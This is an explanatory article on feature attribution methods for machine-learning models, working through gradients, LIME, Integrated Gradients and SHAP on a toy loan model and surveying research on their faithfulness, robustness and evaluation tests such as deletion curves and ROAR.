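# Post-hoc and native feature attributions: faithfulness, robustness and recourse

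## What is a feature attribution, and when is it post-hoc or native?

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input of a machine-learning model, that measures how much each input mattered to one particular output. If a bank's model turns down a loan application, an attribution might give −8 to the applicant's debt and −5 to their income, meaning that both lowered the score and debt lowered it more. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) lists other uses in clinical trials, intensive-care alerts, cancer diagnosis and the study of chemical binding.

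An attribution is post-hoc if it comes from a separate procedure run on a finished model, and native if its numbers are terms that the model adds up in computing its output. The difference is clear enough for a typical large neural network, which adds up no such terms. It is blurrier for simpler models, and some arithmetic is the easiest way to see why.

### One loan decision

Suppose a bank scores applicants on two features, income and existing debt, both in thousands of dollars. Its model f is

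f(x) = 30 + 0.5 · income − 1 · debt

where the input x is the pair of numbers for one applicant. The bank lends to anyone who scores 40 or more. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 20 scores 30 + 20 − 20 = 30, and the bank refuses. The average applicant earns 50, owes 12 and scores 43.

An attribution for the refusal is a vector φ(x) with one entry for each of the model's d features, here income and debt. Real credit models have more features and are often nonlinear, but the same definitions apply.

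The vector φ(x) is local because it belongs to one applicant. Global importance describes the model's behaviour over a whole population. One common global measure, permutation importance, is how much the model's errors grow when a feature's values, such as income, are shuffled at random among the applicants. Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* recommends, in its chapter *Methods Overview*, local methods for odd cases and unusual predictions, and global ones for a model's average behaviour. Local attributions can also expose a fault that overall accuracy hides. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that correctly labelled 94% of unseen newsgroup posts as Christian or atheist. Its attributions for a single post gave weight to words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting" and "Host".

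### Attributions from slopes

The simplest attribution is the gradient:

φ(x) = ∇f(x)

The i-th entry of the gradient at the point x is how fast the score changes when feature i moves a little and the other features stay fixed. For the loan model, the gradient is (0.5, −1) for every applicant. For an image classifier, every pixel gets an entry, and the entries form a heat map.

In a deep network the slope can fluctuate sharply over distances too small to matter to anyone. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, proposed averaging it over n noisy copies of the input:

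φ(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ)

Each εₖ is random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For images, the SmoothGrad paper settles on noise of about 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values and reports little change in the maps beyond 50 copies. The maps were judged by eye because there was no correct map to compare them with.

LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, does without derivatives and needs only the ability to query the model. It generates many variations z of the input, records the output f(z) for each, and fits a linear function g to those outputs, with more weight on variations close to x. The attribution consists of the coefficients of the g that minimises

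Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over the variations. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between x and z grows. Ω penalises complexity, and in practice Ribeiro and colleagues cap the number of features that g may use. For text and images, g takes on/off switches as inputs instead of the raw values (a word is present or absent, a patch of the image is visible or greyed out). On the loan model, a LIME fit to the raw features with an intercept and no cap returns exactly 0.5 and −1, because f is already linear. On a curved model, a narrow kernel (small σ) gives something close to the gradient, and a wide one gives a broader trend.

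### Attributions against a baseline

A slope describes what happens near the applicant, but the applicant may want to know why they got 30 when the average is 43. Answering that requires a baseline, which is a reference input or distribution of inputs against which to measure the attribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) compares this with ordinary blame, where naming a cause means comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. The paper suggests a black image as the baseline for image recognition. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other common choices: a vector of zeros, the population mean, samples from the training data, or something suited to the type of input, such as a blurred copy of the image.

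A small example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows what the gradient misses. Let f rise one-for-one with its single input until the input reaches 1, and stay flat at 1 from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so the feature gets no credit, although the output is 1 and would have been 0 at a baseline of 0. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, collects the slopes along the straight line from the baseline x′ to x:

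φᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢf(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here ∂ᵢf is the slope in feature i, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the slope is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half, so it averages ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole rise in the output.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, also uses a baseline but takes its formula from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the winnings of a group among players who contribute unequally. In SHAP the players are the features. The payoff v(S) of a subset S of features is the model's expected output with those features fixed: hold the features in S at the applicant's values, draw the others from the baseline, and average the output. (There are rival ways of filling in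 the missing features, and they can disagree when features are correlated.) The SHAP value of feature i is then

φᵢ(x) = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The right-hand bracket is the change in payoff when feature i joins S. The left-hand bracket is a weight. Imagine the features arriving one at a time in random order: the weight is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. So a SHAP value is a feature's average contribution on arrival, over all possible orders.

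With two features the calculation takes a few lines. Use the bank's whole population of applicants as the baseline.

- With nothing fixed, the payoff is the average score, 43.
- With income fixed at 40, it is 30 + 20 − 12 = 38.
- With debt fixed at 20, it is 30 + 25 − 20 = 35.
- With both fixed, it is the applicant's own score, 30.

Adding income first changes the payoff from 43 to 38, and adding it second changes the payoff from 35 to 30. Both changes are −5, so income's SHAP value is −5. Adding debt changes the payoff from 43 to 35 if it comes first and from 38 to 30 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is −8. For any linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the average, which gives 0.5 · (40 − 50) = −5 for income and −1 · (20 − 12) = −8 for debt. The attributions start from the average score of 43, not the intercept of 30, although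 Lundberg and Lee's statement of the linear case gives the intercept. An applicant who earns exactly 50 therefore gets a SHAP value of zero for income, however much income matters to the model globally.

For the refused applicant, the methods compare as follows.

| Attribution | Income | Debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, LIME | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | +20 | −20 | 0 |
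| Integrated Gradients, average applicant as baseline | −5 | −8 | −13 |
| SHAP, population as baseline | −5 | −8 | −13 |

Income counts for the applicant in one row and against the applicant in two others. All three results are correct because each row compares the applicant's income with its own baseline, and earning 40,000 dollars is better than earning nothing but worse than earning the average. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they want anyone who publishes attributions to state the assumptions behind them.

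Exact SHAP values take a lot of computation because d features have 2ᵈ subsets, more than a billion for 30 features. Software therefore usually estimates them by sampling subsets or fitting a weighted regression, or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model to reduce the computation.

### Completeness and linearity

Two properties of these methods carry much of the theory, and Bilodeau and colleagues give both a precise form. An attribution method is complete if its numbers always add up to the gap between the output and the average output on the baseline:

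φ₁(x) + … + φ_d(x) = f(x) − E[f(X)]

with X drawn from the baseline. SHAP is complete because, in any order of arrival, the changes in payoff lead step by step from the average output to f(x), so they must sum to the difference, and averaging over orders preserves the sum. Integrated Gradients is complete by the fundamental theorem of calculus, provided the model is smooth enough. The gradient is not complete: its entries for the loan model sum to −0.5, which is not the gap of anything in particular.

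Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs. Between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients attributes all of that rise to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from baseline to input, while Shapley's formula gives each input ½. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

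Linearity concerns models without interactions, in which the effect of one feature never depends on the value of another. Such a model is a sum of one-feature functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d). An attribution method is linear if feature i then gets exactly the attribution it would get in the model fᵢ alone. (Sundararajan and colleagues use the same word for a different requirement, that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models equal the weighted sum of their attributions.)

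SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both linear, and for SHAP the proof is short. When feature i joins a subset S, the average of fᵢ over the baseline gives way to the applicant's own value fᵢ(xᵢ), and every other function contributes to the payoff just as it did before. The change is therefore the same for every S. Since the weights in Shapley's formula sum to one,

φᵢ(x) = fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[fᵢ(Xᵢ)]

A feature's SHAP value in such a model is its own function, minus that function's average.

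### Attributions that are part of the model

An additive model is one that its designers restrict to this kind of sum:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d)

The intercept β₀ is a constant, and each fᵢ is a curve you can plot. Training finds these curves. Older versions used splines for them. *BAM* (2026), which proposes a model of this family, describes newer versions such as Explainable Boosting Machines, which build each curve from boosted decision trees, and neural additive models, which give each feature its own small neural network. Many versions also include terms for pairs of features. Lenders have long used a simpler relative, the scorecard, which divides each feature into bands and assigns points to each band. According to *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026), scorecards of this type still dominate much of regulated lending.

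One can explain an additive model's score by reading off its terms. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) uses the terms of each prediction as its local explanation, but cautions that exact terms may still make little sense to an expert in the field, who may then want to prune or extend the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) builds language models with native attributions, and defines an attribution as native if the variables that receive credit are part of the computation that produces the output. A gradient is not native under this definition, even though it comes from inside the network, because the network does not add up the gradient's slopes to get a score.

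Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, point out that every function is additive if its terms may involve all the features at once. Calling a model "additive" is therefore informative only when each term involves just one, two or three features. A term for a pair of features, such as income and debt, belongs to neither feature alone. The model does not determine how to divide that term between them, so dividing it requires a further decision.

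Now return to the loan model, which is additive. Its native terms for the refused applicant are +20 for income and −20 for debt, on top of an intercept of 30. The SHAP values are −5 and −8. These look like rival explanations, but the average income term is 25 and the average debt term is −12, and subtracting those averages from the native terms gives −5 and −8. The bank could just as well write its model as

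f(x) = 43 + 0.5 · (income − 50) − 1 · (debt − 12)

which gives every applicant the same score as before and has the SHAP values as its native terms. So even a native attribution involves a choice of baseline, in the decision about how much to leave in the intercept.

An attribution is native if its numbers are terms in the sum that produced the output being explained, so the name of a method cannot settle whether an attribution is native. SHAP is the standard example of a post-hoc method, and its values on a deep network are post-hoc. On an additive model without interactions, however, SHAP returns the model's own terms, shifted by constants. Boosted tree ensembles usually count as opaque, but the chapter *Methods Overview* gives an example in which limiting each tree to a single split makes the ensemble something like an additive model, with terms that can be read directly. The scale of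 the output also matters. A logistic regression adds up terms to get log-odds, and a feature's effect on the probability has to be computed afterwards.

### What people want from an attribution

An attribution is faithful if φ(x) reflects how the model reaches its output, whether or not the numbers look plausible. It is robust if a small change in the input causes only a small change in the attribution, which Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, express as the continuity of φ. Recourse is a change people can make to their own features to get the decision they want, and an attribution that provides recourse must point towards such a change wherever one exists. For example, the refused applicant is ten points short, and paying off 10,000 dollars of debt would reverse the decision.

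## Does SHAP recover the terms of a model whose terms are known?

SHAP recovers each term, minus the term's average, if the model has no interactions and the calculation draws the missing features from the baseline independently of the known ones. This holds even if the terms are curved or stepped and the features are correlated with each other. Bordt and von Luxburg trained an additive model on a census benchmark and ran the standard SHAP package on it with default settings. For the feature they plotted, the estimated SHAP values fell almost exactly on the model's own curve.

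Most models that people want explained do have interactions, and for those the answer is less comfortable.

### How SHAP divides an interaction

Take two independent features a and b, each with an average of zero, and the model

f = 3a + 2b + 4ab

At a = 1 and b = 1 the output is 9, and the average output is 0. With only a fixed, the expected output is 3, and with only b fixed it is 2. So a adds 3 if it is fixed first and 9 − 2 = 7 if it is fixed second, and its SHAP value is the average of the two, 5. Similarly, b adds 2 if it is fixed first and 6 if it is fixed second, so its SHAP value is 4.

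Now take g = 5a + 4b, which also outputs 9 at this point and has the same SHAP values, 5 for a and 4 for b. Setting b to 0 lowers g by 4, which matches b's SHAP value, but it lowers f by 6. A reader therefore can't tell from the SHAP values alone whether b's value equals the effect of removing b.

Bordt and von Luxburg explain where the information goes. The payoffs v(S) define a piece for every group S of features:

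f_S = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(L)

The sum runs over all subsets L of S, including the empty set. For a single feature, the piece is the payoff with that feature fixed minus the average output. For a pair, it is what remains of the pair's payoff after subtracting the average and the two single pieces. At (1, 1) the pieces of f are 3 for a, 2 for b and 4 for the pair. The pieces always sum to the model's output, whatever the model. The SHAP value of feature i is a linear combination of them:

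φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ fᵢⱼₖ + … + (1/d) f₁…d

The first sum runs over all pairs that contain i, the next over all triples that contain i, and so on. The fractions appear because a group's piece enters the payoff only when its last member arrives, and in a random order each member is equally likely to be last. In the example, a gets 3 + ½ · 4 = 5.

A feature can affect the output and still have a SHAP value of zero, because contributions with opposite signs can cancel. In the model h = −2a + 4ab, the SHAP value of a at (1, 1) is −2 + 2 = 0, although setting a to 0 would change the output from 2 to 0.

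Interactions are visible when you compare SHAP values across many inputs. For f, the SHAP value of a is 3a + 2ab, so at a = 1 it is 5 if b is 1 and 1 if b is −1. If you plot a feature's SHAP values against the feature's own values, a model without interactions gives a single curve, while interactions spread the points vertically. This check is easy to do and doesn't require the model's formula.

The baseline matters more here than in the loan model, where it only shifted each term by a constant. Suppose the average of b is 1 instead of 0, while the function and the input stay the same. Then f at (1, 1) has SHAP values of 7 for a and 0 for b, because b equals its average and part of the term 4ab now counts as an effect of a alone. A model with interactions can be written as a sum in many ways, and each choice of payoff selects one of them, which makes it difficult to ask whether SHAP "recovers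 the terms" of such a model.

To show interactions explicitly, Bordt and von Luxburg define n-Shapley values, which assign a number to every group of up to n features. With n = 1, these are ordinary SHAP values. With n = 2, the values for the original example are 3, 2 and 4, so f and g can be told apart again. They prove that if a model has interactions among at most n features, its n-Shapley values are exactly the pieces defined above. When n equals the number of features, this holds for every model.

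An explanation with a separate term for every group of features can be long and needs a lot of data. Ten features have 1,023 nonempty groups, and the terms for large groups are hard to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on checkerboard functions, whose output depends on k features only jointly. With enough samples, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. They could detect a seven-way interaction reliably but not measure it well, and with too few samples the estimates contained lower-order effects that did not exist. Real classifiers vary a lot in how much they rely on high-order interactions. In their experiments, a random forest trained on an income-prediction task relied on interactions of very high order. A nearest-neighbour classifier had more interaction than accuracy required, since an additive model with no interactions tended to predict better.

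### Correlated features

So far the calculation has filled in missing features without regard to the known ones. This is interventional SHAP, so called because it computes what the model would output if someone set the features in S by hand. The alternative is conditional SHAP (Bordt and von Luxburg call it observational), which fills in the missing features with values that are typical given the known ones:

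v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Lundberg and Lee's original paper defines the payoff this way, but its popular Kernel SHAP algorithm approximates the interventional version. The two versions agree when the features are independent.

When features are dependent, interventional and conditional SHAP can give very different attributions. Let f = a, and let b be an exact copy of a that the model never uses. If both have mean zero, then at a = b = 1 interventional SHAP gives 1 to a and 0 to b. In conditional SHAP, fixing b at 1 implies that a is also 1, so fixing either feature alone raises the expected output from 0 to 1. The feature fixed first gets the full 1, and averaging over the two orders gives each feature ½.

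Partial correlation has subtler effects. Bordt and von Luxburg work out the model x₁ + x₂, where both features are normal with mean 0 and variance 1 and have correlation ρ. The conditional SHAP value of x₁ is

φ₁ = (1 + ρ/2) · x₁ − (ρ/2) · x₂

With ρ = 0.8, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, conditional SHAP gives values of 1.4 and −0.4, so it fails to return the model's terms even though the model is purely additive. The second feature is at its average and its term contributes nothing, but it gets a negative value because someone with x₁ = 1 would be expected to have an x₂ of 0.8.

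People describe the choice between the two versions as being true to the model or true to the data. The argument for being true to the data is that interventional SHAP evaluates the model on inputs that cannot occur. In the copy example, it computes v({a}) using points such as a = 1 and b = −1, which no real person has. This is harmless for f = a, but a flexible model can output almost anything at such points because training never constrained it there, and those outputs affect the attribution. Conditional SHAP avoids this problem. It also gives the same attribution to f = a and to the model that outputs b, which is reasonable in a way, since no observation could distinguish the two models.

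On the other side, an auditor who wants to know whether a bank's model uses an applicant's age does not want age to get credit merely because it is correlated with income. And an applicant who manages to change b without changing a will find that the score stays where it was. (If the auditor worries about proxies for age, the correlation is itself of interest, but then it should be measured as a correlation.)

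Interventional SHAP is clearly better than conditional SHAP for recovering the terms of a model, though neither is right for every purpose. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that interventional SHAP recovers an additive model no matter how strongly the features depend on each other, while the guarantee for conditional SHAP requires independent features. They consider this a statistical reason to prefer interventional SHAP, separate from any causal argument.

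### A test against known terms

Proofs about exact SHAP values do not establish how well the software performs. In *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) built models whose terms they knew and compared those terms with the output of five methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, SHAPR, MAPLE and partial dependence plots (PDP). SHAPR estimates conditional SHAP values. MAPLE fits a local linear model, using a random forest to decide which data points count as close. PDP takes the model's average output when one feature is set to the given value.

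They generated 2,000 formulas with between 2 and 1,024 independently drawn features and interactions among up to three of them. They also trained models on four real datasets: Boston house prices, the COMPAS records on reoffending, FICO's home-equity credit applications and a reduced-size version of the MNIST handwritten digits. The models were spline-based generalized additive models (GAMs) and neural networks (NNs) that add the outputs of separate subnetworks. For the digits, they used a convolutional network whose filters each cover two pixels.

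A method that gives one number per feature has no separate number for a term that involves a pair of features, so Carmichael and Scheirer added up the numbers of all features linked by interactions and compared the totals. They also converted each method's output to a common scale, for instance by adding back the averages that SHAP subtracts. Their main measure was cosine distance, which is 0 if two lists of contributions point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The average distances on the real datasets were as follows.

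| Data and model | PDP | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston, NN | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS, GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS, NN | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| FICO, GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
| FICO, NN | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

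(The version of SHAPR they used could not handle categorical features.)

SHAP is the most accurate method in every row by a wide margin. It was also the most accurate on the generated formulas, but every method got worse as the number of features, the number of interactions or the order of the interactions increased. SHAP produced explanations for 91% of the formulas, PDP for 82%, MAPLE for 80%, SHAPR for 40% and LIME for 39%. LIME appeared to improve with more features, but only because the large formulas it could explain were simple.

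These failures could matter a great deal to a user. One feature in the Boston data encodes the share of Black residents in each town, and the neural network used it to predict prices. SHAP's estimate matched that feature's effect closely. SHAPR's estimate was noisy, LIME captured little more than the effect's average level, and MAPLE missed it. PDP, LIME and SHAPR gave several effects the wrong sign in their worst explanations for the Boston GAM.

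Part of LIME's error comes from how it is measured. Carmichael and Scheirer multiply each LIME coefficient by the feature's value and compare the result with the model's term. This works for linear terms, but for a term x² at x = 1, a very local LIME fit correctly finds a slope of 2, which gives a contribution of 2, while the term is 1. SHAPR's values should also differ from the model's terms on the Boston data, because the features are correlated and SHAPR estimates conditional SHAP values. The generated formulas have independent features, so SHAPR's trouble with interactions there must come from estimation.

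SHAP's good scores show only that the software estimated totals well. By completeness, exact interventional SHAP values for a set of features that interact only with each other always sum to the set's joint contribution minus its average. Adding the values up before the comparison therefore removes any effect of how SHAP divides an interaction, so a distance of 0.001 is not evidence about whether 5 and 4 were good values for a and b.

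SHAP's worst published mismatch is an average cosine distance of 0.492, which Carmichael and Scheirer report for the expression x₁ + exp(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁. By the same reasoning, Shapley's formula cannot be the cause, because both features belong to one group and exact values would have matched. The estimated average is a plausible cause, because x₄/x₁ becomes very large when x₁ is close to zero and the software represented the whole dataset by 100 summary points.

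Carmichael and Scheirer answer the question in their title with a nuanced "no". That seems too harsh for SHAP on models of moderate size, but another test was less favourable to SHAP. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) computed exact Shapley values for decision trees trained on six small datasets with yes/no features, and compared them with the output of the SHAP package. The package ranked the features in the same order as the exact values for only 3.53% of 3,200 inputs. Some of the errors may be swaps between nearly tied features, which matter little, but more than 70% of the inputs had over four pairs of features in the wrong order, in models with at most ten features.

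### An irrelevant feature with the largest value

Huang and Marques-Silva object to Shapley values even when they are computed exactly. One of their examples, from *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), has four features that are each 0 or 1. The output is 1 if x₄ = 1 and exactly one of x₁, x₂ and x₃ is 0. Otherwise the output is 0. The input to explain is (1, 1, 1, 1), for which the output is 0.

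Their criterion for importance comes from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the current output, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if removing any feature would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. In the example, fixing x₁, x₂ and x₃ at 1 guarantees an output of 0. If any of the three is left free, setting it to 0 can change the output to 1. So {x₁, x₂, x₃} is the only minimal sufficient set, and x₄ is irrelevant. Asking which features must change to get a different output gives the same division, because changing any one of the first three is enough and changing x₄ never helps.

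This calculation of the SHAP value of x₄ treats all 16 inputs as equally likely. The amount x₄ adds depends only on how many of the other three features have already been included.

| Others already fixed at 1 | Expected output without x₄ | Expected output with x₄ = 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row has probability ¼ in a random order, so the SHAP value of x₄ is 11/64, or about 0.17. The average output is 3/16, so the four values sum to −3/16. By symmetry, the other three features get −23/192 each, or about −0.12. The largest value in absolute terms therefore belongs to x₄, the only irrelevant feature.

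Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for any number of features from four up. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) went through all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. In 1.90% of them, an irrelevant feature has the largest Shapley value for at least one input, and such inputs make up well under 1% of all the cases they checked. A milder fault, in which an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, occurs for at least one input in 61.72% of the functions. In the six trained decision trees, it occurred for 3.1% to 59.4% of inputs, depending on the dataset.

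Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, show that the same failure occurs in regression models, so it does not come from treating the classes 0 and 1 as numbers to average. In one of their examples, the output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it is −5 if x₂ = 0 and 3 if x₂ = 1. At the input (1, 1), fixing x₁ determines the output, yet x₁ has a SHAP value of 0 and x₂ has a SHAP value of 1. The cause is the cancellation described earlier: the piece for x₁ alone is 1, the piece for the pair is −2, and the SHAP value of x₁ includes half of the pair's piece, which cancels the 1. They also construct continuous regression models, including smooth ones, with the same defect.

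A good reply to all this is that SHAP values account for the gap between this output and the average output, whereas relevance concerns what guarantees this output. In the four-feature example, an output of 1 is impossible without x₄ = 1, so learning that x₄ = 1 doubles the expected output as long as the other features known so far do not already determine it. The other three features then bring the expectation down to 0. This correctly accounts for the change from the average of 3/16 to the output of 0. The example also doesn't violate the rule that a feature without influence gets a value of zero, because that rule applies to features that do not affect the output for any input, and x₄ does affect it elsewhere, for instance at (0, 1, 1, 1).

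The reply defends the mathematics of Shapley values but not the way many people use them. Someone who wants to change this output and starts with the feature that has the largest Shapley value will set x₄ to 0, after which the output is 0 whatever else they do. Marques-Silva and Huang reject looking only at features whose Shapley values have the "right" sign as a general remedy, though it might help here, where the value for x₄ is positive and the others are negative. In 11.65% of the four-feature functions, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign.

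Huang and Marques-Silva suggest ranking features by how often they occur in minimal sufficient sets, with more weight on small sets, so that an irrelevant feature always scores zero. One can also keep Shapley's formula but set the payoff to 1 if a set is sufficient and 0 if it is not. In the example, x₁, x₂ and x₃ then get ⅓ each and x₄ gets 0, which suggests that the problem comes from using the expected output as the payoff rather than from Shapley's formula. But these scores no longer add up to the gap between the output and the average, and they do not show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. For a regression model, someone also has to decide how large a difference in output counts as a change.

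Such repairs also take a lot of computation. The number of minimal sufficient sets can grow exponentially with the number of features. For one class of Boolean circuits, exact SHAP values are quick to compute, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete, which means computer scientists believe no fast method exists. Any score that is zero for exactly the irrelevant features could be used to decide relevance, so Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that a corrected Shapley value is unlikely to be fast to compute even where the ordinary one is.

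## How can one test whether an attribution is faithful?

Checking an attribution against a model's terms requires knowing those terms, and people usually want explanations of models that nobody understands that well. An expert can instead judge whether the attribution makes sense, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that this measures plausibility, which is how well an explanation convinces people, rather than faithfulness. Human judgement can measure only plausibility, because anyone who could tell that an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

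In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge would act on reasons that played no part in the prediction, whereas an odd explanation might at least make the judge suspicious.

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject tests of whether explanations help people do a task as measures of faithfulness. A program could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights because they would learn to distrust the model when they saw highlighted punctuation, but the highlights would not show which words the model used.

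They expect every attribution method to fail on some input, because an explanation simpler than the model has to leave something out. They therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is on a given model, task or group of inputs, instead of declaring it faithful or unfaithful. They would apply the same tests to models advertised as inherently interpretable.

### Removing the important features

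Most tests assume that removing an important feature should change the output. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven language datasets, defines two measures based on this idea. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for a text x, and let R be the set of words that the explanation picks out.

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without R)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(R alone)

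Suppose a model calls a film review positive with a probability of 0.95, and the explanation consists of the words "superb" and "moving". If the probability falls to 0.40 without those words, comprehensiveness is the drop of 0.55. If the probability is 0.90 with those two words alone, sufficiency is the drop of 0.05. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. When the explanation is an attribution, the words tested are the k words with the highest scores. DeYoung and colleagues also include in their benchmark words that human annotators marked as evidence, but they treat agreement with the annotators as a measure of plausibility only.

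A deletion curve avoids having to choose k. The tester removes the top feature, then the top two, and so on up to L features, and averages the fall in the output:

(1/(L + 1)) · Σₖ [m(x) − m(x without the top k)]

with k running from 0 to L. The sooner the output falls, the higher the average. An insertion curve goes the other way, adding features to a blank or blurred input in order of importance. Removal and insertion tests are still standard. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, uses them to audit recent language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of text.

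These tests need only a few extra queries to the model. Their main flaw is that an altered input, such as a photograph with half its pixels blotted out, is unlike anything in the training data. If the output changes, the model may have lost information it relied on, or it may just be extrapolating badly from an unusual input.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how large this effect can be. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour reduced an image classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on images altered in the same way reached 63.53% accuracy. So the remaining tenth of the pixels still contained most of the information needed to classify the images, and most of the drop occurred because the original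 network had not been trained on images altered this way.

An attribution can score well on a deletion curve by picking pixels whose removal disrupts the network's prediction, even if the network made little use of them in the intact image. Text has the same problem. Delaunay compares deleting a word with replacing it with a mask placeholder, which keeps the other words in position but inserts a symbol absent from these models' pretraining data. SHAP and LIME also query the model on altered inputs. Because these inputs can differ from the training data, someone can build a model that makes both methods produce misleading explanations.

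### Retraining, and what it costs

Hooker and colleagues propose a repair called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. It has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels, say the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and compare this with the accuracy after removing random pixels.

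If an attribution is good, removing the pixels it ranks highest should lower accuracy faster than removing random pixels. The tester repeats the removal and training for several fractions of pixels, and several times for each fraction because training is partly random.

Hooker and colleagues first tested retraining on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They ranked the features in exactly the wrong order. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell as they removed uninformative features, so a worthless ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed 75% of the features and started removing the informative ones.

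On three large image datasets, the gradient, guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient) and Integrated Gradients did no better than random rankings. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps from several noisy copies of an image, did worse than a single map. However, squaring those maps before averaging them, or taking their variance, beat random rankings by a wide margin.

ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the one being explained. If the original network relied on one of two redundant features, the retrained network can learn to use the other, so accuracy does not fall even though the attribution was right. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend looking for sudden drops in accuracy as more features are removed. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that a retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels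 as cues. For example, if an attribution neatly covers a bird, the missing pixels form the shape of a bird. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR is persistently biased towards blurry maps.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, find that ROAR also mishandles negative attributions. It removes features from the highest value down, so features with large negative values stay in the image longest, even though they can be highly informative. Suppose a network gives two species of bird equal scores, so each has a probability of 50%. A patch of feathers then adds 1 to the first species' score and 2 to the second's. The first species' probability falls to 27%, so the patch gets a negative attribution for that species even though it raised the species' score. ROAR leaves such patches in place, and the new network learns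 from them.

One remedy is to rank features by absolute size. In an example from Cai and colleagues, using this ranking with Integrated Gradients to remove 90% of the features brought accuracy 6% below random removal. This suggests that some of the poor results Hooker and colleagues reported came from the test, not the attributions. Cai and colleagues prefer to retrain on only the top-ranked features, which does not require the attribution to find every informative feature.

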